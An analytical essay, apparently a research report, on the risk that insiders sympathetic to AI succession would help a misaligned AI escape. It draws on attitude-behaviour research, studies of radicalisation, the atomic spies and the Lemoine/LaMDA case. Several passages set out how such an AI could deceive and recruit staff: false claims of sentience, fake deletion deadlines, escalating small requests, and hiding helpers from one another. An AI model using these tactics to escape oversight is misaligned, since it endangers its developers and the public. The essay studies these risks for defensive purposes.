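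A sentient AI that deceives people is a much harder case. If a person lied to captors who were hurting him, we wouldn't take the lie as proof of bad character. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and creating misaligned ones that threaten us. The methods that protect humans from a dangerous AI could make a sentient one suffer.

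So the engineer does have a reason to act. She could tell her managers what she knows, refuse to take part in the retraining, or press the company to stop it and store the model safely. All of these address the AI's suffering without deceiving anyone or giving the AI power over other people. If her managers ignored her, she might be justified in going further, for example by telling the press. Letting the AI escape would be far harder to defend, because a mistreated AI may still hurt people, just as a mistreated prisoner may if he is released.

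The benevolent AI attracts the widest sympathy, but this has little to do with succession. The engineer would help it because malaria drugs save lives, and she would have the same reason if she had never heard of successionism. She might still do better to ask her managers to approve the project, since secrecy makes the drugs harder to check. If they refused, she would have to consider whether an AI that diverts its employer's computers for a good cause would also do so for a bad cause that it mistook for a good one.

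### How an AI could exploit uncertainty

In practice, the engineer wouldn't know which of the three AIs she was dealing with. The timetable AI could learn from its training data what people value in a successor and describe itself that way. It could talk about its suffering to someone who cares about sentience, and mention malaria to a humanitarian.

An AI's claim to be conscious is weak evidence because the AI could easily make it even if it were false. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is conscious. If a conscious model would certainly say so, and an unconscious one that wanted her help would say so 90% of the time, the claim should raise her estimate only to about 11%. To learn much more, she would need evidence that the AI couldn't easily fake, such as research on its internal workings.

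The AI could also admit that she might be wrong and ask her to gamble. It might offer her a 1% chance of a trillion blissful lives, or ten billion on average, which is more than the number of humans now alive. But releasing this AI could also prevent a better successor from creating just as many. If the chance of that is also 1%, the two possibilities cancel out, and the risk to existing humans would decide the matter.

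The AI's best remaining tactic would be to tell her that the company will delete it tonight. This would pressure her to act before she could check its other claims. She couldn't dismiss the warning, because an honest AI facing deletion might tell her the same thing. But she could ask the company to keep a stored copy, which would remove the deadline without letting the AI out.

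## How well do extreme beliefs predict action?

People sometimes act on bad arguments, so successionists might help a misaligned AI even if their beliefs give them little reason to. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how often people act on their attitudes, and terrorism researchers have studied the same question for beliefs that endorse breaking the law. They have found that beliefs help predict behaviour, but that very few people with extreme beliefs commit crimes for them.

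### From LaPiere to Kraus

In the early 1930s the American sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, and he expected many hotels and restaurants to turn his companions away. Only one of the 251 places they visited refused them. Six months later he wrote to all 251 to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said they would not.

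LaPiere's 1934 study became famous as evidence that people don't do what they say, but it has weaknesses. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple. Almost half the places never replied. The letter also asked about Chinese people in general, whereas the staff had met two particular guests travelling with a white professor. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that readers have often misunderstood the study. LaPiere used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, and he was warning that a questionnaire might fail to measure it.

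LaPiere's hoteliers behaved better than their letters suggested, but in the 1960s Lawrence Linn found people who behaved worse than they had said they would. He asked white women whether they would pose with a Black man for a photograph that many people would see. Later he asked them to consent to being photographed, supposedly for a racial integration programme. The two answers conflicted for 59% of the women, and the gap was widest among those who had expressed the more favourable attitudes. An engineer might similarly say in a survey that she would help an AI escape, then refuse when she had the chance.

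In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the research and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour rarely exceeded 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. He concluded that attitudes were more likely to be "unrelated or only slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related to them.

Later reviewers were more optimistic. In *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (1995), Kraus combined 88 studies and found that attitudes substantially predict future behaviour. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, gives an average correlation of 0.41 for acts of average difficulty under average social pressure. If half of a group favoured an act and half of the group did it, that correlation would mean that about 70% of those in favour did it, compared with 30% of the rest. An advertiser would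 find this useful, but a security officer who relied on it to predict what individuals will do would be wrong about three people in ten.

Kraus found that attitudes predict behaviour better when people are certain of them, hold them steadily, can easily bring them to mind and formed them through direct experience. Someone who briefly agrees with successionism during a dinner conversation is therefore unlikely to act on it. An engineer who has thought about it every day for years and spends her working hours talking to AI models is more likely to, though even she has no direct experience of AIs governing humans.

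*The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency* (Wallace, 1993) reviewed 240 studies and found that attitudes are better at predicting whether people will approach or avoid something than whether they will help or harm somebody. Collaboration involves helping an AI and usually harming its developers, so beliefs may predict it less well than they predict, for example, whether someone will attend a talk about AI succession.

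### General opinions and particular acts

In their 1977 review, *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein found a better explanation for many of the disappointing results: many researchers had measured a broad opinion and then tried to predict one narrow act. Ajzen and Fishbein described any act by what the person does, to what or whom, in what context and when. They found strong correlations only in studies where the attitude and the behaviour matched on at least the action and its target.

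Attitudes can predict an action much better when they are about that specific action. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) asked women about their attitudes to contraception and found out two years later whether they had used the pill. Attitudes to birth control in general had a correlation of only 0.08 with using the pill. The correlation was 0.32 for attitudes to the pill, 0.53 for attitudes to using it, and 0.57 for attitudes to using it during those two years.

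"AI may succeed us" is a general attitude, and an especially vague one, because it leaves open which AI and what anyone should do about it. "I would disable a safeguard for this system" specifies an action and a target. Adding "tonight, if the company were about to delete it" would also specify the time and the context. Someone who agreed with the first statement might be horrified by the second, while an employee who has never thought about succession might agree with the second because she believes the model is suffering.

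*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021) notes that general attitudes correlate well with patterns of behaviour, but not with specific acts. One reason is that the effects of chance and mood tend to cancel out over many occasions. A successionist's beliefs might be quite useful for predicting which books he will recommend, which conferences he will attend and which AI laws he will oppose over the next ten years, but they would be much less useful for predicting whether he will report a particular alert on a particular night.

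### Radical opinion and radical action

Political violence is a useful comparison for AI successionism, because many people hold extreme political beliefs and very few commit serious crimes for them. The comparison is imperfect, since believing that AI should replace humanity isn't a crime and needn't involve approving of one.

*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes opinion and action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at the bottom, then sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top people who feel personally obliged to use it. The action pyramid starts with people who do nothing and rises through legal activism and illegal action to terrorism, which the paper defines as illegal action that targets civilians. People can skip levels in both directions on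 either pyramid, and someone can be near the top of one and at the bottom of the other.

A similar opinion pyramid for successionists would have people with no view at the bottom, then people who would welcome AI successors, then people who think it is acceptable to break the law for an AI successor, and at the top people who feel obliged to. Judging by their public remarks, Sutton and Schmidhuber are no higher than the second level.

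McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. They draw partly on polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That would be about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds who had taken part in jihadist action. The estimate is rough. Five hundred people would be 1% of 50,000, but 100 would be 0.2%, and some of those who acted didn't hold radical beliefs. People may also tell a pollster that violence is justified without having thought much about it.

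The gap also exists outside politics. McCauley and Moskalenko cite research in which up to 91% of college students reported homicidal thoughts, though almost none of them will ever kill anyone.

McCauley and Moskalenko's distinction between legal activism and illegal action is especially relevant to people who campaign for AI succession. Their *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026) again treats the two as separate dimensions and recommends promoting non-violent activism. Giving speeches about AI succession doesn't mean that a person is close to committing sabotage. But *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of risk factors for radicalisation, found a correlation of 0.44 between intending to take part in legal activism and intending to take part in political violence. Advocacy may therefore be some evidence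 of willingness to go further, even though most advocates won't.

### What moves people besides belief

Wolfowicz and colleagues combined 127 studies covering 206 samples from 20 countries. They analyzed three outcomes separately: attitudes that support political violence, intentions to take part in it, and actual involvement. The table gives some of their average correlations, with a dash where they reported no average.

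| Factor | Radical attitudes | Radical intentions | Radical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Friends involved in crime or radicalism | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Online contact with extremists | – | – | 0.31 |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | – | 0.19 |
| Recent job loss | – | – | 0.37 |
| Criminal history | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
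| Previous imprisonment | – | – | 0.63 |
| More education | −0.07 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |

Radical attitudes are more closely related to intentions than to behaviour, as one would expect, since intending to do something is easier than doing it. They predict behaviour no better than a person's friends or online contacts do. Previous imprisonment has the largest average correlation with behaviour, though it is based on only two samples.

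These figures don't show the effect of changing a person's beliefs or friends. Of the 206 samples, 186 came from studies that measured everything at about the same time, so it is often unclear which came first. McCauley and Moskalenko mention research on jihadists who joined a militant group through friends or relatives and adopted its ideology only afterwards. Similarly, an employee who helped an AI for money might later persuade himself that he had done it for the future of intelligence.

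Case histories give a better idea of how people move from opinion to action. Some want revenge for harm to themselves or people they love. Others follow a friend, seek excitement or status, or want to escape personal problems. Many start with small favours, such as carrying a message, and take on more serious tasks later. McCauley and Moskalenko think several of these routes can lead people without radical beliefs to radical action.

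Opportunity also affects whether people act on extreme beliefs. Humam al-Balawi posted jihadist writings online for months but did nothing else until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. The journey gave him the means and a target for an attack, and he later carried out a suicide bombing at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan.

Some people act only when somebody asks them to, and a small request can make them more likely to agree to a bigger one. In a 1966 experiment in California, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had been asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign on the same subject. Later experiments have generally found smaller effects, but it would be an obvious technique for an AI to try. For example,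 an AI might ask an engineer to overlook a trivial rule long before asking her to ignore an escape.

People who act alone are the hardest for the two-pyramid model to explain, because no group draws them in. McCauley and Moskalenko think that some are lonely, depressed people with a grievance, while others are socially connected and unusually sympathetic to victims of injustice. Their example of the sympathetic kind is Clayton Waagner, who used anthrax threats to shut down abortion clinics across the United States. He decided to act while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter and thinking of all the similar bodies lost to abortion. An insider who took pity on an AI could also act alone, and would need no help if she already had the right passwords.

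### One view and 100,000 people

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 people, one in ten holds some extreme view. Across the whole group, one person in 1,000 commits a crime that the view might encourage, and people who hold the view are ten times as likely to commit it as those who don't.

Let *r* be the rate among people who don't hold the view, so that the rate among holders is 10*r*. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

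0.1 × 10*r* + 0.9 × *r* = 1.9*r* = 0.001

So *r*, the rate among non-holders, is about 0.053%, and the rate among holders is about 0.53%. Of the 100 people who commit the crime, about 53 are among the 10,000 holders and 47 are among the other 90,000.

Holding the view is therefore a weak predictor of what someone will do. If the authorities treated all the holders as future criminals, they would be right about 53 people and wrong about 9,947, and would miss the other 47 criminals. They might also create new grievances. McCauley and Moskalenko warn that targeting people for their ideas can provoke a backlash and multiplies the number of enemies by about a hundred.

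The view still matters for the group as a whole. If people who hold it committed the crime at the same rate as other people, there would be about 53 crimes instead of 100. But persuading people to give up the view might not prevent the other 47, because something else, such as anger or violent friends, might cause both the view and the crimes.

The results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. This table holds the overall rate at one in 1,000 and varies how common the view is and how much more likely its holders are to act.

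| Share who hold the view | Holders' likelihood compared with others | Holders who act | Share of all those who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 0.53% | 53% |
| 10% | 2 times | 0.18% | 18% |
| 2% | 10 times | 0.85% | 17% |
| 2% | 2 times | 0.20% | 4% |

There is only thin evidence on how common successionism is, but it is compatible with about 2% of AI researchers holding the view. If that figure is right, the lower half of the table is more relevant. At that rate, even if successionists were ten times as likely to act as other researchers, most of the people who acted would not be successionists. Sympathy for successionism could matter more or less in a particular company, depending on who held the view and what they had access to.

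The example also shows why we can't judge a rare danger by the size of a correlation. In the original group of 100,000, the correlation between holding the view and committing the crime is only about 0.045, although holders commit more than half the crimes. Even if every criminal held the view, the correlation would be below 0.1, because nearly all holders commit no crime. The average correlation of 0.30 that Wolfowicz and colleagues found between radical attitudes and behaviour comes from samples in which people who had acted were far more common than terrorists are in the population. Some of their studies of behaviour compared known terrorists with non-violent radicals, and others asked people to report their own political violence, including acts much less serious than terrorism. We therefore can't use 0.30 to estimate how many believers will act.

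### Applying this to successionists

Nobody can repeat this research for successionists, because it would mean comparing those who helped a misaligned AI with those who did not, and we know of no group who helped. The lack of past cases is only slightly reassuring, because we don't know how many successionists have had an opportunity to help such an AI, and the number may be close to zero. Even if 1,000 had each had a good opportunity and none had taken it, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

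AI researchers are also very different from most of the people in studies of terrorism. Previous imprisonment is one of the best predictors of political violence, but it would be of little use at a leading AI company, where few people have been to prison. Education shouldn't reassure us much, since its correlation with radical behaviour was close to zero. Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals. According to McCauley and Moskalenko, the non-violent radicals were more likely to have studied at university and to have had jobs. This result is more encouraging, but the study was small and looked at people deciding whether to kill.

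An insider might be able to help an AI without violence, just by closing an alert. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* suggests that beliefs influence an act less when people think it is difficult, so this insider might be more likely to act on her beliefs than someone who would have to build a bomb. She would still risk her career and possibly prison, and she might fear that the AI would hurt people. The atomic spies, who were educated professionals with valuable secrets, are a closer comparison in this respect.

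The biggest difference between AI successionists and political extremists is that a misaligned AI could recruit successionists itself. Many people with extreme political beliefs never meet anyone who asks them to commit a crime. A misaligned AI might talk to thousands of employees every day, learn who sympathised with it, and give each sympathiser a grievance, instructions and a small first task.

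Suppose, for illustration, that believers act only if somebody asks them, and 5% of those asked say yes. If human recruiters reached one believer in ten, 0.5% of believers would act, compared with 5% if an AI asked them all. The real increase would probably be smaller, because recruiters tend to approach the most willing people first. Even so, the rate of action among people nobody has asked could be a poor guide to what they would do if an AI asked them.

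The AI would also risk being reported each time it asked. If one in ten employees would report such a request, the chance that none of 20 would do so is only about 12%. A cautious AI would therefore approach very few people, and it might use employees' public statements or private chats to identify those who already thought that machines should inherit the Earth.

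## What did atomic scientists who sympathised with the Soviet Union do?

The United States, Britain and Canada built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War in the Manhattan Project. It is the closest historical case of technical experts with access to a decisive technology sympathising with an outside power. Some of them passed secrets from the project to the Soviet Union. Others who worked on the bomb had been Communists but, as far as anyone knows, gave the Soviets nothing.

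According to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, historians would name either Klaus Fuchs or Theodore Hall as the most important of the atomic spies. Both were physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and both volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in the early 1930s and fled to Britain in 1933, when the Nazis came to power. In 1941 he began work on Britain's atomic project. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* places his first offer to the Soviets in late 1941, a few months after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. He approached Jürgen Kuczynski, another German Communist in exile, and was soon passing research to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The National Archives catalogue gives the date as 1942 but also records that he volunteered.

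Fuchs later said he believed that the Soviets had a right to know about the bomb, which the British and Americans were keeping from them even though they were Britain's allies. Dick White, who later ran MI5, thought Fuchs's motives "relatively speaking pure" compared with those of spies who wanted money. Fuchs did accept small sums for expenses. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Soviet officers routinely pressed cash on their sources so as to blackmail them later.

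In his confession, extracted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs says he first meant only to tell the Soviets that work on a bomb was going on. When they asked for details, he agreed to supply them. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the kind of uranium that can fuel a bomb. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he gave away the principle of the plutonium bomb, in which ordinary explosives crush a ball of plutonium until it detonates. He called this "the worst I have done". After the war, at Britain's Harwell laboratory, he began to worry about what he was handing over and held some of it back. He last passed information in early 1949, about seven years after he started.

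Klaus Fuchs told his interrogator that he had kept his Communist and democratic loyalties "in two separate compartments", as Time reported, so that he could be fond of his colleagues while deceiving them. He was facing trial, and MI5 describes his confession as somewhat partial, so he may have exaggerated his inner struggles. It is easier to believe that his spying escalated gradually, because his access was also growing and the plutonium bomb he later gave away had not yet been designed in 1941.

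### Theodore Hall

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and went to Los Alamos in 1944, where he first learned what the project was. That October he went home on leave and looked for a Soviet spy to talk to. The historian John Earl Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project (2017) that this took a lot of effort, because one can't walk into an embassy and ask for the intelligence officer.

Hall's friend and former Harvard roommate, Saville Sax, helped him. Gusterson (2023) writes that the two men contacted the Soviet consulate in New York and gave it the names of physicists at Los Alamos, then detailed information about the design of the plutonium bomb. Hall did not know that Fuchs was doing the same. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, whose book on Hall came out in 1997, believe that Hall was the first to tell the Soviets about the method of crushing the plutonium.

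In a statement about his motives, Hall said he had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war, The Spokesman-Review reports. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* adds that he feared a fascist government might take power in the United States. Gusterson mentions a more immediate cause, a report at Los Alamos that General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, had told physicists the bomb's "real" target was the Soviet Union.

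Hall thought the world would be safer if two powers had the bomb. A patriotic American could have thought so too, and none of this amounts to wanting the United States to lose a war. But Hall was also a young Communist, which probably made it easier for him to trust Stalin with it. He made his statement more than fifty years later, after the Cold War had ended without either side using the bomb on the other, so he may have remembered his reasons as better thought out than they were.

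His forecast also missed that having the bomb could make Stalin more willing to allow a war. Haynes says that when Stalin finally let North Korea attack the South in 1950, one of his three stated reasons was that the Soviet Union now had the bomb. The Soviets would have built one eventually, but Haynes thinks the spies made the work much quicker and cheaper.

Like Fuchs, Hall seems to have expected to do less than he did. He "anticipated a very limited contact", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. The FBI later investigated him for months, but he never stood trial.

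### Sympathisers who refused, failed or did nothing

The records of other people around the project don't support the generalisation the prosecutor made from Fuchs's case when Fuchs pleaded guilty in 1950. *Fuchs Pleads Guilty*, a newspaper report of the hearing, quotes the prosecutor as saying that supporters of the Communist Party believe they must become "potential traitors to their own country".

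| Person | Sympathies | Who made the first move? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Nunn May, British physicist | Communist | Soviet officers in Canada | He gave them a report and samples of uranium |
| David Greenglass, Los Alamos machinist | Joined the Young Communist League at 16 | His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, through Greenglass's wife | He gave them sketches of bomb parts and took $850 |
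| Joseph Weinberg, Berkeley physicist | Communist | Weinberg, according to Haynes | The FBI overheard him, and he lost his job on the project |
| Martin Kamen, Berkeley chemist | Sympathetic, not a Communist | A Soviet officer in San Francisco | The project dismissed him after they had lunch |
| Robert Oppenheimer, head of Los Alamos | Probably a Communist until early 1942 | Soviet intelligence, repeatedly | He refused |
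| Frank Oppenheimer, physicist and Robert's brother | Had been a Communist | Unclear | No known spying |

Historians dispute whether Robert Oppenheimer was a member of the Communist Party. He denied it under oath, and his biographers Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin believed him. Haynes and Klehr, in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, conclude from FBI wiretaps and other evidence that he belonged to a secret party group at the University of California, Berkeley, and quietly left around the time he joined the bomb project. He also called together his Communist graduate students and urged them to leave the party, and some did.

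The agency later called the KGB tried to reach Oppenheimer from 1941 to 1945. Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project that Moscow kept berating its officers in the United States for failing, until Weinberg told them that Oppenheimer had become hostile to their cause. A document published by the Wilson Center argues that Oppenheimer cooperated, but acknowledges that the most important Soviet files are still sealed. Haynes and Klehr reject the claim.

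In 1943 Haakon Chevalier told his friend Oppenheimer about a man who could pass information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer turned him down but waited several months before telling the authorities, and then gave at least three versions of the story (Fortune, 2023). He was probably protecting his brother. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might refuse to help a misaligned AI but still keep quiet about a friend who was helping it.

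Frank Oppenheimer may be the best counterexample to the prosecutor's claim. According to The New York Review of Books, Robert brought Frank and several left-wing students into the early work on the bomb. Frank said he had left the party by the end of 1941, but Haynes and Klehr doubt it. If they are right, he was still a Communist while he worked on the bomb, but there is no good evidence that he gave away any of its secrets.

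Some of the other apparent refusals are weaker evidence, because the army dismissed people as soon as it suspected them, without waiting to see what they would do. Kamen said he and the Soviet officer had talked about nuclear medicine, which may be true, but nobody knows what he would have done if the officer had asked for more. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, had probably been spying for a year or more when FBI agents saw him with a GRU officer. The army called him up and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war.

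Even people who agreed to spy did not always do what the KGB wanted. Russell McNutt, a Communist engineer, joined a firm designing plants for Oak Ridge, the uranium centre in Tennessee, after Rosenberg urged him to. The KGB wanted him to move to Oak Ridge, but he stayed where he was because he had a family and had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York.

Fuchs, one of the spies, avoided political conversation at work and was known for obeying security rules. Hall, another spy, had obvious left-wing sympathies but passed his security check anyway, according to Kirkus Reviews. Groves's security staff read letters and listened to telephone calls, but Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they didn't catch a single spy at Los Alamos.

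### How many sympathisers spied?

About 200,000 people worked on the atomic projects of the three countries. In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy named four people with access who had betrayed the project or probably had: Fuchs, May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The committee had no proof that Pontecorvo had spied before he left. Historians have since added others to the list. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) counts four wartime spies at that laboratory alone: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified only in 2019.

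More people may have passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union than have been identified. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a dozen or more were executed or imprisoned for it, and that no one knows how many got away. Decoded Soviet cables contain cover names that nobody has matched to a person, and very little from the archives of the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence agency, has become public.

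Even 20 spies would be only one in 10,000 of the people on the project, but this figure is misleading because most of the 200,000 knew nothing worth stealing, and many didn't know they were working on a bomb. The committee estimated that only a few hundred people could have given the Soviets "sweeping data of vital significance". If there were 300 such people, including Fuchs, May, Greenglass and Hall, then at least 1.3% of those with vital access spied.

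Predicting what sympathisers will do requires knowing how many of those 300 sympathised with the Soviet Union, and nobody seems to have counted. If 30% did, the four spies would be about 4% of the sympathisers, and if only 10% did, they would be about 13%. These are guesses about a very small group, and a broad definition of sympathy would lower the share, but both figures are well above the 1% or less that research on political radicals would suggest.

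A wider count gives a much lower rate. Haynes and Klehr report in *Venona* that the decoded cables identify 349 citizens and residents of the United States who had secret dealings with Soviet intelligence in any field. The committee thought in 1951 that the country still had several tens of thousands of Communists. If there were 50,000, including all 349, the rate would be 0.7%. The true rate could be lower, since not all of the 349 were party members and, as *The Nation* suggests, Soviet officers may have listed as agents people who thought they were just chatting with a friendly diplomat.

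Most American Communists had no secrets to give, and no one from Moscow ever asked them for any, whereas the physicists had secrets that Soviet intelligence badly wanted. This probably explains much of the difference between 0.7% and the higher rates, though the numbers are too rough to prove it.

### Americans who spied after 1947

Few later spies resembled Fuchs or Hall. Katherine Herbig has studied American spies for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which advises the American government on whom to trust with secrets. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses published sources to cover 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Herbig codes each person's sole or primary motive. One of these motives, "divided loyalties", means putting another country or cause, such as communism, before the United States.

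| Began spying | People | Mainly money | Mainly divided loyalties | Money at all | Divided loyalties at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 44% | 22% | 60% | 25% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 63% | 18% | 78% | 24% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37% | 35% | 55% | 45% |

The last two columns show Herbig's counts of all motives, including minor ones, divided by the number of people in each group. Over the whole period, money was the main motive for about half of the spies and divided loyalties for about a quarter. Most of the rest were disgruntled with their employers or wanted to please someone. A company that looked only for ideological sympathisers would miss most spies like these.

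Loyalty became more common as a motive after 1990, but part of the rise comes from how Herbig chose her cases. The most recent group includes more people who leaked documents, broke export laws or acted as foreign agents, and only 78% committed classic espionage, compared with about 95% before. The trend was stronger in her 2008 study. The Washington Times (2008) reports that 17 of the 37 Americans who had spied since 1990 acted mainly from ideology or allegiance, and ten for money. Herbig warned then that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to show a trend.

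"Divided loyalties" also covers both ideology and attachment to another country. A naturalised American who helps the country where his parents live may have no ideological motive, and History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation* attributes the recent increase mostly to this kind of patriotism. According to *Treason 101*, a government guide based on the same database, ideology became a much less common motive after the 1940s. People have no family ties to AIs, so the 35% figure probably overstates how strongly a belief like successionism would motivate them.

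Herbig's data can't show how likely a sympathiser is to spy, because her sample contains only people who spied. Her coders also had to judge motives from press reports and court records, and she notes that spies tend to give flattering justifications once caught. A financial motive may be easier to establish, since payments leave bank records.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Soviet intelligence had officers assigned to find sympathisers, but for years they did it badly. By early 1941, Stalin's purges had left its New York office with one experienced officer. Moscow sent the office a list of leading atomic scientists to approach, but it never made proper contact with any of them. The KGB had avoided using Communists as sources because the FBI would suspect them first. In 1942, with the Germans deep inside Russia, it turned to the American Communist Party, which could identify sympathisers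 and vouch for them.

A misaligned AI would have no political party to ask for recruits, but it could look for sympathisers among the employees who used it. Like the KGB, it would face the problem that known sympathisers attract suspicion. An engineer who had publicly praised AI succession would be an obvious suspect after an escape. The Soviets were also short of staff, and they sent one overworked courier, Harry Gold, to collect information from both Fuchs and Greenglass. After Fuchs described him to investigators, Gold confessed and led the FBI to Greenglass, who then named Rosenberg. An AI would not have this staff shortage, so it could deal with each helper separately and tell none of them about the others.

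Insiders would also find it much easier to volunteer. Hall had to search New York for somebody who would take his information, which gave him time to change his mind. An engineer who works with a model every day could offer to help it by typing a sentence.

In other ways the atomic spies had far more reason to help than an AI company insider would. The Soviet Union was an ally, and its soldiers were dying in enormous numbers fighting the Nazis. The committee found signs that May had justified his spying by thinking that atomic research might help a poorer country develop its industry. A spy could therefore believe he was helping millions of people without harming his own country. An insider who released a misaligned AI might endanger everyone she knew, and would need to care a great deal about the AI itself, or about some distant future, to think it worthwhile.

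The spies also thought they knew what they were supporting. Communism had a public programme, and the Soviet government had been in power for more than twenty years, yet many sympathisers were badly wrong about it. An insider would know much less about the aims of an AI that had been hiding them from its developers.

Fuchs could also change his mind. He had given the Soviets a great deal by the time he began to hold information back, but they still had to build their own bomb. A change of mind might come too late for someone who had helped an AI escape, because the AI might not need their help again.

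Hall's fear of a monopoly could easily recur. An engineer might become convinced that her company's leaders were going to use an obedient AI to seize power, and let a disobedient one escape to stop them, even if she had no wish to see AI replace anybody. But Hall gave the bomb to a government that could be restrained by the threat of retaliation against its cities. An escaped AI with copies on computers worldwide might be much harder to deter, and the engineer could end up giving it the monopoly she had tried to keep from her company's leaders.

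## What have technologists already done on an AI's behalf?

We know of no technologist who has done for an AI what Fuchs and Hall did for the Soviet Union. But a few have acted on an AI's behalf, or may have lost a job for saying that AI should succeed us. The engineer Blake Lemoine went furthest when he broke Google's rules for the sake of a chatbot in 2022, and Google fired him.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

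The chatbot was LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which Google had trained to hold human-like conversations. Lemoine came to believe it was a person. Thubron's *Google has fired the AI engineer who said its chatbot is sentient* reports that LaMDA likened being shut down to death in the conversations Lemoine published.

Lemoine first took his evidence to his superiors. Fortune (2022) reports that a Google vice president and the company's head of responsible innovation rejected his claims, and that he then went public. A spokesperson said there was "lots of evidence against" LaMDA being sentient.

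Reports disagree about whether Google suspended him before or after he went public. Thubron says Google put him on paid leave for publishing the conversations. BusinessTech's *Google suspends engineer who claimed AI bot had become sentient* says Google had already suspended him by then, for sharing confidential information with third parties. The second version is more likely, because it puts the start of his leave early in the week and the Washington Post's interview with him on the Saturday. He also wrote a post about his suspension titled "May be fired soon for doing AI ethics work". If he was suspended first, he carried on after a clear warning and knew he might lose his job.

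Lemoine also put LaMDA in touch with a lawyer. Lodewick (2022), in *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, reports that Lemoine denied hiring the lawyer and said that LaMDA had asked for an attorney and he had only made the introduction. According to TechSpot's summary of his account, the lawyer came to his house, talked to LaMDA and began making filings for it, and Google responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Google denies sending one. Lemoine also contacted members of the government and argued that Google should ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it.

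Google fired him in July 2022, and both he and the company confirmed this to reporters, according to the South China Morning Post. In a statement quoted by Red Herring, Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and accused him of persistently violating its employment and data security policies.

Lemoine helped an AI against the wishes of the company that owned it, which puts him near the far end of the scale from private approval to active help. But collaboration requires a misaligned AI, and there is no good evidence that LaMDA was pursuing any goal of its own. It produced plausible replies, and a chatbot may well say it wants rights when an engineer asks about them. Lemoine also acted openly. He shared conversations, not the model itself, and a judge could have dismissed anything the lawyer filed. Legal help for a misaligned AI could still do harm, for example if a court order delayed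 its retraining, but the company could argue against the order.

He also does not seem to have been a successionist. Fortune (2023) reports that he later compared the relationship between humans and AI to that between an owner and a dog, and stressed the owner's responsibilities. Someone who thinks of AIs this way wants humans to treat them better, but still expects humans to be in charge.

The case is worrying because LaMDA was far weaker than the models of 2026 and had no apparent plan to win anyone over, yet an experienced engineer gave up his job for it. He was one person at a very large company, so the case doesn't suggest that such behaviour is common. But it does show that pity for an AI can be enough to make an insider defy his employer, even if he doesn't believe that AI should replace humanity.

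### Michael Druggan's posts

Michael Druggan held views much closer to successionism, but no one has reported that he did anything for an AI except argue. He was an engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, until 2025. TechIssuesToday, a small website, says that he called his philosophy "worthy successor", Faggella's term. He believed that a being's moral importance comes from its intelligence and emotions, not its DNA. He also believed that creating superintelligence is "worth the risk" even if it threatens humanity.

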